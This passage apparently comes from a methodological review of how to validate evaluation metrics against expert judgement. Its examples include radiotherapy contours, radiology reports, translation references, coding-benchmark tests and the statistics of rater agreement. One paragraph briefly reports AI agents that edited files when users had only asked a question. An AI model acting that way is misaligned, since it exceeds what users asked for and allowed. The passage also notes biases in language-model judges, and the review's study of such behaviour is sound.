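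Only the correlations for the aorta and the oesophagus were statistically significant. The positive one for the left bronchial tree could easily be due to chance, since each organ had at most 11 outlines. Shape and overlap are somewhat related to effort, though. Across nine organs and six geometric measures, 13 of 54 correlations were significant, when chance would produce about three. But nobody could have used Dice to predict the time savings. The trachea and the spinal canal had almost the same Dice score, yet the software saved time on the spinal canal and made the trachea take longer.

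Delopoulos and colleagues suggest that physicians take more care near the tumour, that complicated shapes need more manual work, and that physicians differ in drawing style. Added path length, a metric designed to reflect editing, measures how much of an outline's length a clinician has to redraw. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) reports that even this metric had a correlation of only −0.38 with the relative time saved.

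The direct remedy is to time a sample of corrections, but few researchers do. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of software that outlines treatment targets from prompts. In six, a radiation oncologist assessed whether the outlines were acceptable, and only two reported how long contouring took, although saving time is a common reason for using such software.

The missing information can also concern the patient. For *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 test cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank several draft X-ray reports. In three cases, the right ranking depended on the patient's age or the reason for the X-ray. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at 75 but may need follow-up at 25. Eight existing metrics failed all three cases. This is unsurprising, because they compare the draft only with the reference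 report and can't take account of a patient's age unless somebody supplies it.

### Errors that count alike but matter differently

In other cases the metric penalizes the defect, but too little. Suppose an organ has a volume of 100 cm³. The 10 cm³ closest to the tumour receive a dose of 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) and the other 90 cm³ receive 5 Gy. Two automatic outlines each miss 10 cm³ of the organ and include nothing outside it, so both have a Dice of 2 × 90 / (90 + 100), or 0.947.

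| | Dice | Mean dose to the outlined organ | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outline | 1 | 10.5 Gy | 60 Gy |
| Outline that misses the far side | 0.947 | 11.1 Gy | 60 Gy |
| Outline that misses the side next to the tumour | 0.947 | 5.0 Gy | 5 Gy |

The first error hardly changes the calculated dose. The second halves the mean dose and hides the overdose entirely, so a planner who trusted that outline would approve an unsafe plan.

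Tozuka and colleagues found a real case of this. Using the radiation doses that 34 patients had received in the pelvis, they calculated the dose to the bladder and rectum twice, once with the expert outlines and once with the software's. In one patient, the dose to the most heavily irradiated 2% of the rectum exceeded the clinic's limit with the expert outline but met it with the software's. The software's outline missed the part of the rectum next to the high-dose area, which made the calculated dose 4.25 Gy too low. False alarms were more common, occurring in five bladders and seven rectums, but these at least prompt someone to check.

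An average Dice can also hide a large difference between two systems. *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on 30 patients with breast cancer. One was a standard pre-built model, and the other had the same design but was trained on 50 patients from the researchers' own hospital. Their mean Dice values, 0.948 and 0.954, were not statistically significantly different. In a blind test, three reviewers then judged whether they could use each outline for planning without editing.

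| Reviewer | Accepted from the pre-built model | Accepted from the locally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist at the same hospital | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Oncologist at another hospital | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Medical physicist | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The reviewers also judged 17 parts of each outline separately, which helps explain the gap. They accepted 11% to 21% of the pre-built model's borders, against 71% to 84% of the locally trained model's. Errors at the top and bottom of the heart take up little of its volume and barely affect Dice, but they can lie close to the treated breast. When the first oncologist accepted the top border, the whole outline was acceptable 86% of the time. For the left main coronary artery, the figure was 42%, the same as this oncologist's acceptance rate over all 60 outlines. A good outline of that artery therefore didn't help predict whether the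 whole outline was acceptable. These percentages may overstate the importance of some borders, because the locally trained model was better at nearly everything.

Calling the correlation "illusory" is a little too strong, however, because for two of the three reviewers, accepted outlines had a significantly higher Dice than rejected ones. The difference was only about 0.01, no larger than the normal spread between outlines, so Dice can't be used to sort individual cases. Nearly all the outlines also had a Dice close to 0.95, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Local drawing conventions may also explain part of the gap in acceptance, since they would suit the locally trained model, although the oncologist from another hospital strongly favoured that model too.

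The remedy is to weight errors by their consequences. *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* tested a weighted version of Dice on pelvic organs. The weighted version had a correlation of −0.54 with the error in the dose to the most irradiated 2 cm³, compared with −0.15 for ordinary Dice. Weighting makes less difference where an error anywhere on the boundary matters. In *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, which studied the treatment target instead of the surrounding organs, the correlation between ordinary Dice and the change in how closely the dose fitted the target had an absolute value of 0.63.

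### Radiology reports and the severity of errors

Written reports have the same problem. A report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side may differ from the correct one by a single word, but *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that the error could lead to a procedure on the wrong side of the chest.

Many researchers test metrics for radiology reports on ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 chest X-rays. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare pairs of reports on the same X-ray and check how often each metric gave the higher score to the report with fewer errors. Guessing would be right half the time. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) used 100 other pairs of reports and correlated each metric with the number of clinically significant errors.

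| Metric | What it compares | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Word sequences | 45.1% | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of word meaning | 57.5% | 0.20 |
| CheXbert | Presence or absence of 14 conditions | 59.3% | 0.41 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Findings, body parts and how they relate | 65.3% | 0.16 |
| GREEN | Errors found by a language model | 73.9% | 0.43 |
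| CRIMSON | Errors found by a language model and weighted by severity | 76.9% | not tested |

BLEU does worse on ReXVal than it would on ordinary AI output. The candidates are real reports on other patients, and the dataset's creators picked one of the four for each X-ray because it had a high BLEU score, so that report ranks high on BLEU however many errors it contains. However, BLEU's weak correlation in *RadOT-Eval* doesn't depend on this selection.

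Comparing reports on different X-rays causes another distortion. Complicated cases have longer reports and more chances for error, so in ReXVal report length alone had a rank correlation of 0.55 with error count. For *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each case. A useful metric should correlate negatively with errors. Across all cases, GREEN's correlation was only −0.18, BLEU's was not significant, and CheXbert gave slightly higher scores to reports with more errors. Among reports on the same case, BLEU's correlation strengthened to −0.15, close to GREEN's −0.20.

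CRIMSON tackles severity directly. A language model lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is merely worth noting, and 0 if it is normal for the patient. Leaving aside partial credit for findings with a wrong detail, a report with more right than wrong gets the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weight of correct findings} - \text{weight of invented findings}}{\text{weight of all findings in the reference}}$$

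Suppose the reference mentions a tension pneumothorax (a life-threatening lung collapse), which has a weight of 1, and an extra rib in the neck, which has a weight of 0.25. A draft that mentions only the rib scores 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. One that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.25, or 0.8. A simple count would give both drafts 0.5, because each mentions one of the two findings.

The measured benefit of the weights is modest. Baharoon and colleagues correlated CRIMSON's error counts with the radiologists' counts of significant errors in ReXVal. The rank correlations were 0.72 to 0.74 without weights and 0.77 to 0.80 with them, while GREEN's unweighted count reached 0.71 to 0.80. CRIMSON passed all 30 of its creators' own test cases, and GREEN, the next best metric, passed ten. But the creators wrote those cases to test the principles they had built into CRIMSON. Schwartz and colleagues,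 who had no stake in CRIMSON, found a difference of only three percentage points between the two metrics.

ReXVal may understate the value of weighting, because its radiologists classed errors only as significant or insignificant. They also gave no explanations, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, so nobody can find out which errors worried them most. A few words about each error would have made the dataset much more useful for this purpose.

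### Wrong gold labels and other right answers

When experts accept outputs that the metric scored low, the gold label is the first thing to check. The WMT translation campaigns allow this check because their annotators also mark errors in the human references, treating them like the output of another competing system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the Japanese–Chinese reference came second of 15, the English–Spanish one eighth of 15, and the two English–German references sixth and ninth of 19.

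The best system's lead over the best reference was small, between 0.13 and 0.43 points per segment on a scale where a minor error counts as 1 point. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair, though the range is partly due to some annotators being stricter than others. Even so, a metric that rewards similarity to these references may not give the best translation the highest score.

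Kim and colleagues also damaged references on purpose. They took human-edited German, Chinese and Korean translations of 705 English segments and made seven kinds of change, such as adding a sentence or swapping one name for another. They then scored the same machine translation against both the clean and the damaged reference. A sound metric should give a higher score with the clean one. The metrics did this reliably for most kinds of damage, but less reliably for swapped names.

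| Metric | Segments that scored higher with a swapped name in the reference |
|---|---|
| chrF | 98% |
| BERTScore | 95% |
| UniTE | 65% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% |

The last two metrics were wrong in only about a quarter of segments, so Kim and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that no metric detects swapped names. The chrF figures are also hard to trust. Replacing a name in the reference should reduce its overlap with an unchanged translation, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average, and by more when fewer names had changed. The language model that made the swaps may also have reworded the references, bringing them closer to the translations.

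Wrong names can still affect the choice of a system. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs under chrF and one to three under the two best metrics. They recommend reporting a reference-free metric alongside the usual one and examining segments where the two disagree. Such disagreements were good indicators of untranslated fragments and references that belonged to another sentence. With xCOMET, they detected swapped names no better than chance, so somebody has to compare the names with the source text.

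In coding benchmarks, the tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests were too strict and required an implementation that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete work. No engineer reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

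Broken tests can put outputs in either of the disagreement cells. If no model could pass a task with broken tests, the highest possible score on SWE-Bench Pro would be about 70%. But the best reported score is 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least a third of those tasks, either because the tests were weak or because it guessed the unstated requirements. Dropping those tasks could therefore raise one system's score and lower another's.

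Where several answers are right, the researcher needs to do more than correct the label. A second expert can label a sample without seeing the original gold labels, and the researcher can score the new labels as if they came from a system. If two oncologists' outlines of the same organ have a Dice score of 0.85, a program that also gets 0.85 may have made no mistakes. Tozuka and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no such baseline, so some of their low scores may reflect ordinary differences between experts.

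### When the experts are wrong

Experts can miss defects that a calculation would reveal. Tozuka and colleagues report which of the outlines with a changed dose result had already failed the visual review. The rectum outline that hid the overdose is not among them, so the four reviewers evidently passed it. They may have noticed the gap and expected someone to fix it, since their criterion allowed for corrections, but nobody would have known from their ratings alone that the outline had a problem.

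Experts can also misunderstand what they have to judge. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator reviewed 30 records of AI agents' work to check the verdicts of automatic judges. The annotator and the judges disagreed on three cases. In each, the user had only asked a question, but the agent had edited comments or documentation in a file without changing the program's behaviour. The researchers concluded that the annotator had misread the scoring rules. They may be right, but they were testing their own judges, and three identical misreadings suggest that the rules were unclear. Someone without a stake in the outcome should decide whether the annotator was wrong.

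A third risk is that presentation influences the rating. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes two such biases in language models that score other models' answers. Authority bias is a preference for answers with citations, whether or not they are correct, and beauty bias is a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong. Busy experts might do the same, but evidence about models doesn't establish that.

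The evidence for that is weaker. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), human raters compared answers with the same main text, one of which had an added cue, such as an appeal to authority. On a scale where 3 meant no difference, the average ratings for the authority cue were between 2.96 and 3.04. One such cue lowered a language model's scores by 0.79 points. However, people can probably discount a cue more easily when everything else is the same, and a false reference in a long technical answer could be much harder to spot.

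A small experiment can show whether headings and references raise a particular panel's ratings. The researcher prepares some outputs in two versions, one with headings and references and one in plain text, and gives each expert only one version of any output. If the formatted versions get higher ratings on average, the experts should rate plain text from then on, unless the formatting is part of what users need. In either case, someone should open the references.

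### Settling disputes with a second review

The second review should examine evidence that depends on neither the gold label nor the first rating, such as the original scan, the source text, a dose calculation or a run of the program. Another expert's opinion doesn't show who is right. Agreement among several judges raises confidence, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't prove that any one of them is valid.

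The reviewer also needs a question that evidence can answer, such as "Is there a nodule in the right lung?" Asking "Is this a good report?" would only produce another opinion. A qualified person who took no part in the first round should answer before seeing the metric's score or the earlier rating. OpenAI's engineers similarly judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before reading the automatic analysis.

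*DeepFact* (2026) had experts label factual claims over several rounds. They first labelled the claims on their own and noted how confident they were. They then read an AI agent's verdict and reasoning on each claim, and changed their label if the agent had stronger evidence. The organisers told them that both their own labels and the agent's contained mistakes. This process can correct errors, but experts may also abandon a right answer because the agent argued persuasively, so their first labels should be kept.

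Reviewers need to be able to leave a case undecided. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators could mark a claim as supported, not supported or impossible to tell from the evidence. They used only the evidence provided, not searches or prior knowledge, and ignored evidence about a different person with the same name. Even under these rules, two annotators agreed only 78% to 84% of the time, so at least some disputes are worth giving to two reviewers.

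The systems can turn out to be wrong more often than one might expect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked 998 cybersecurity questions that a filter had flagged because of disagreement over the answer. A language model looked up authoritative sources for each question, and two people confirmed its verdict in 46 of 50 sampled cases.

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
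| Gold label correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Gold label wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both answers wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

If the researchers had replaced the gold label in every dispute, they would have made almost three correct labels wrong for each wrong label they fixed.

Reviewing only disputes creates a bias. Reviewers find labels that are wrong where the systems are right, but miss those where both are wrong in the same way, so nearly every correction raises the systems' scores. Schwartz and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in radiology, where comparing the draft with the reference can't reveal a finding that both omit, and someone has to look at the X-ray. The researcher should therefore include some outputs from the two agreement cells, which also keeps reviewers from assuming that every case contains a mistake.

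The researcher can then assign each settled dispute to one of the four causes and start with the most harmful cause, which may not be the most frequent. Unsettled disputes should count for neither side. If they make up a large share of all disputes, the question the experts were asked was probably too vague to have an answer.

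## Choosing the experts and what to ask them

Asking experts a clear question at the start is easier than repairing a vague one later, since few panels have time to rate everything twice. Whoever sets up a panel has to choose its members, what they rate, the rating scale, the number of ratings per output and how to train the experts. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, varied several of these choices on one benchmark at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

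### Five experts and 200 research questions

The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, scores reports that AI systems write to answer computer science research questions. A language model computes four scores for each report. Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. Coverage (the study's term is "answer recall") is the share of required points that the report includes. Language models also write the checklist of required points. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. The overall score is the average of the four.

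Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, through a freelance marketplace at about $31 an hour. For each of 200 questions, two experts each read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the study has 600 pairs. Each expert spent 45 to 50 minutes on a set, and the judging took more than 300 hours in total and cost roughly $10,000.

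The two experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one declared a tie and the other preferred one of the reports. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such one-sided ties get half credit. That is impossible, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The figure would fit full credit, which would mean that 27.9% of pairs were one-sided ties and that the experts preferred opposite reports on only 17.1%.

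The automatic overall score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts matched each other. Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth of six and the automatic score ranked second. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 58.9%, and the correlation between the two rankings of systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all reports into the same format so that style wouldn't favour any system, and they suspect the reformatting made Elicit's reports harder to read. Anyone who reformats outputs for a blind review should check that each one still reads as its maker intended.

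### A separate question for each quality

A panel that gives only an overall preference can't show which part of a metric works. Over the 600 pairs, the relevance score matched the experts' preference 34.5% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers (first report, second report or tie) would do about as well. The score might be useless, or it might accurately measure a quality that rarely decides which report an expert prefers.

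Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller rounds in which the experts also judged each quality separately. The experts marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. In one round, four experts each chose five existing questions in or near their field, which gave 60 pairs. In the other, all five experts each wrote five questions from their own research, which gave 75 pairs.

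| Automatic score | Near field: matches overall preference | Near field: matches separate question | Own research: matches overall preference | Own research: matches separate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
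| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

For coverage, the match between the score and the experts more than doubled in both rounds, so comparing the score with overall preference had badly understated how well it works. For citation precision, the match hardly changed. The experts had picked their own claims to check, and often not the ones the language model had picked. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the model had also judged, and agreed with it on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. Those figures count single judgements instead of preferences between reports, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but giving the experts and the metric the same material is clearly better.

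The separate questions had a flaw, though, because the experts' instructions reused the text of the language model's prompt, including its definitions. The higher match therefore shows that the model applies those definitions much as people do. It is weaker evidence that the definitions describe a good report, since experts who had written their own definition of relevance might have ticked different passages.

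The order of the questions may also have mattered. In the two smaller rounds, the experts gave their overall preference after judging the separate qualities, and the overall score matched that preference on 65.0% and 57.3% of pairs, compared with 51.6% when they gave only a preference. The topics in the smaller rounds also suited the experts better, so the order may not be the cause. Still, an expert who has just spent half an hour checking relevance and citations is likely to be thinking about them when choosing a favourite. It is safer to ask first whether the output is usable as it stands, in the expert's own terms, and then ask about single qualities. The extra questions raised the time for three reports to 90 minutes, so a panel with little time can ask them about a subsample.

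### How close the experts should be to the material

The automatic score matched experts better on questions near their field (65.0%) than on questions from their own research (57.3%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can judge like a researcher with general knowledge of the area but not yet like a specialist. If so, testing a metric against a panel of near-experts would overstate how well it works for specialist users.

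The result has several other possible explanations, and the simplest is chance. The percentages are 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75. The difference of 7.7 points has a standard error of about 8.4 points, even if every pair is treated as independent. Treating them that way overstates the evidence, because three pairs come from each question.

The two rounds differed in more than expertise. Hwang and colleagues couldn't get access to Elicit for the second round, so they used another system, Falcon. Leaving out Elicit had raised the score's agreement with the experts in the main round, so it should have done the same here, but Falcon's reports may have been hard to judge for other reasons. The mathematician joined only for the second round and supplied 15 of its 75 pairs. If the score still matched the other four experts on 39 of 60 pairs, it must have matched the mathematician on 4 of 15, slightly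 below what guessing would give. That would be low for one expert, but it can't be ruled out without results for each person.

The questions may have been harder to score. Language models wrote the checklists, and they may write worse ones for a narrow question from someone's current research, in which case the gold label would be at fault. Specialists' standards may also be more personal. Only one expert judged each question in these rounds, so nobody knows whether a second specialist would have agreed. If two specialists would agree on only 55% of pairs, a match of 57.3% is as good as anyone could expect.

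A second follow-up gives the original reading some support. Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 passages where they and the language model had disagreed about relevance, usually with the model's reasoning, and let them keep their answer, switch, or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their answer 15% to 17% of the time in both rounds. They switched to the model's answer significantly more often on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions. Specialists were evidently harder to persuade, but this doesn't show that they were right. Relevance is also the one quality on which the score clearly matched specialists better (54.7% against 43.3%). A cleaner test would have a specialist and a near-expert rate the same reports.

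For now, the choice of experts should follow from the intended use. If specialists will rely on the output, the panel should include at least some specialists working on their own questions. It should also include people from more than one workplace, because experts can mistake local habits for quality, as with the heart outlines that suited the hospital where the software was trained.

Lay raters are a good choice when they are the users. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two languages spoken in Namibia, proposes five to ten native speakers per item instead of one or two academics. They would rate how well a translation preserves the meaning and how naturally it reads. Fluent speakers can judge both, but most people can't tell whether a contract clause is enforceable. The plan also mixes translations known to be good or bad into each session and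 drops raters who misjudge them. The same check can show whether lay raters are good enough for a task. If they miss serious planted errors, the panel needs experts.

### Choosing a scale

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people evaluate the same eight texts, two from each of four language models. Each person used one of four evaluation methods, with five people per method.

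| Method | Average time | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each text on a scale | 26 minutes | Llama 2 |
| Say whether each text meets a criterion | 33 minutes | Llama 2 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | Llama 2 |
| Compare texts in pairs | 61 minutes | Luminous-Base |

GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under every method, so only the middle of the ranking changed. Different people used each method, which may explain the change. The difference in time is easier to explain, because eight texts make 28 pairs and 16 would make 120. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed.

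Pairwise comparison is useful for choosing between two systems whose outputs are close in quality. For most other purposes a rating scale is better, because it is quicker and also shows whether the preferred output is any good. The scale works best when the experts also decide whether to accept or reject the output. The panel should agree in advance what each point on the scale means in practice, for example that 4 means "usable after five minutes of corrections".

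### Measuring rater reliability

Before comparing a metric with the experts, the organiser needs to know how well the experts agree with one another. A percentage is a poor guide because some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each judge 100 outputs and disagree on 16 of them, eight in each direction.

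| | Both accept | Both reject | They split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good outputs | 80 | 4 | 16 | 84% | 0.24 |
| Good and bad outputs | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 0.68 |

In the first row, each expert accepts 88 outputs, so they would agree on about 79% by chance, and their actual agreement of 84% is only slightly higher. The experts had few bad outputs on which to show that they can tell good from bad, so the low kappa doesn't prove that they were careless.

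Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights, two ratings that differ by $d$ on a scale of $m$ points get a credit of $1 - d^2/(m-1)^2$. On a five-point scale, a difference of one point earns 94% credit and a difference of two earns 75%. *RECITE* (2026) used this coefficient for ten experts who judged rewritten eligibility criteria from 0 to 4, and found values between 0.53 and 0.82 among them. An automatic judge reached 0.69 with the experts on that scale but only 0.29 on a yes-or-no version. A yes-or-no answer loses information about partial agreement, but partial credit also raises the score on the five-point scale, so the gap overstates the benefit of using that scale.

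Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If that averages 0.6 for the same output and 2.0 for random pairs, alpha is 0.7. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel whose members rate different outputs.

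The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ measures how much raters differ in strictness, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ covers everything else. With variances of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0, the ICC is 0.40. If every expert rates all the systems equally often, differences in strictness affect every system equally. A second version of the ICC therefore leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and gives 0.44 here.

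*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when several raters all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when they don't. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical ratings that the organiser intends to average. Studies should also report percentage agreement alongside any of these coefficients, because the same ratings can look good or bad depending on the measure. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, pairs of human raters gave exactly the same score 46% to 53% of the time and were within one point of each other 78% to 82% of the time, while alpha was between 0.67 and 0.72.

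Measured agreement also depends on whom each rater is compared with. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys judged 341 items and agreed with the majority verdict on 83.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.64. The description suggests that each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority. If so, the figure overstates their agreement, because two of the three automatically match the majority whenever they split two to one. Attorneys who tossed coins would match it 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. In that case, 83.4% means that all three agreed on about half of the items, and that any two of them agreed on about 67%. Comparing each rater with the other raters avoids this problem.

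All these coefficients depend on how much the outputs differ. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the two systems were far apart in quality and on 55.3% when they were close. A panel that looks reliable on a mixture of excellent and terrible outputs may be much less reliable when the buyer has to choose between two good systems.

### More raters or more outputs

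Averaging several ratings of an output cancels part of their error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability $r_k$ of the average of $k$ ratings from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.67 (1.2/1.8), the average of five has 0.77 (2.0/2.6), and the average of six has 0.80. Averaging preserves the differences between outputs but reduces the error variance, to a third with three experts and a fifth with five. The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If they all learned the same mistaken rule, their average will consistently repeat the mistake.

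With a fixed budget, more ratings per output mean fewer outputs. Suppose the panel can give 150 ratings to one system, and the ratings are scaled so that a single rating has a variance of 1, with 0.4 from real differences between outputs and 0.6 from error. The standard error of the system's average over $n$ outputs with $k$ ratings each is then $\sqrt{0.4/n + 0.6/(nk)}$.

| Ratings per output | Outputs | Reliability for one output | Standard error of the system's average |
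|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Five ratings per output are best for judging single outputs, but one per output is best for comparing systems. This is because rating a new output reduces the uncertainty from both variation between outputs and variation between ratings, while rating the same output again reduces only the second.

Data from professional translators support this. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, with three translators rating every document. They simulated smaller studies and checked how often repeating a study preserved all the significant differences between systems. For the same number of ratings, rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents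 twice. They also recommend that the same person rate all systems' translations of a given text, so that a strict rater affects every system equally, and that all raters do the same amount of work. For English to Chinese, the average correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they both rated.

Other researchers give the opposite advice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons based on public ratings of content such as toxic comments, and found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few. They suggest as many as 100, with fewer items. Much of the conflict comes from the task, because people have real differences of opinion about what is offensive. Some of the measures in these simulations also assess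 how closely a model reproduces the average or the spread of opinion on each item, which takes many ratings to estimate. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, also favour more raters, but in their simulations with toxic comments, one rating per item was enough when they scored models by simple accuracy.

Pandita and colleagues point out that ratings from a small panel aren't independent, because the same few people rate many outputs. Ignoring this can make a borderline result look stronger than it is. In a simulation with 5,000 ratings of chatbot safety, the p-value for a difference between two models was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account.

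Rating more outputs can't make up for having too few experts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that, for models that learn from human preferences, a fixed number of raters leaves some error however many examples each one rates. Suppose experts differ in how much they prefer System A to System B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Five experts leave a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.13 points, even after rating a million outputs. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the ranking of five systems became stable only with about 200 raters. A panel of five can detect large differences between systems, but it can detect small ones only if its members have largely similar preferences. If the panel finds no difference, the systems may still differ. Lee (2026) concludes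 from large sets of preference data, in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, that inconclusive comparisons often result from too few judgements.

A sensible plan for comparing two systems combines both approaches. All five experts rate both systems' outputs for the same 10 inputs. They then split another 50 inputs equally, with one expert rating both systems' outputs for each input. Each expert gives 40 ratings, half of them for the shared inputs. The organiser uses the shared inputs to estimate reliability, which is needed to correct the metric's correlation with the panel. The other inputs make the comparison more precise.

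### Training raters without teaching them the metric

Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions, and a practice round is the easiest way to find it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends first testing whether experts apply the written standards consistently. If their agreement, measured by alpha, is too low, senior experts look for the ambiguities that caused the disagreements and revise the standards. They test an automatic judge against the experts only after this, since a judge can't reliably follow standards that people interpret in different ways.

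Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, a study of whether chatbots that give mental-health support encourage users to think for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme with 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply is, and agreed on the correct codes for a set of examples. Seven graduate trainees, most of them in clinical psychology, coded about 400 items on their own, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then coded 400 more. The table gives the share of the trainees' codes that matched the experts'. For six attributes, some neighbouring codes also counted as a match.

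| Reviewer | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The six reviewers who improved gained 4.6 points on average. The workshop probably helped, but the second round used different examples, which may have been easier, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Badawi and colleagues excluded the seventh reviewer, whose agreement had declined and was the lowest overall. The decline was only 0.9 points, well within chance, but the reviewer also finished seven points behind the next lowest, which is more telling. The exclusion raised the panel's average only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.8%.

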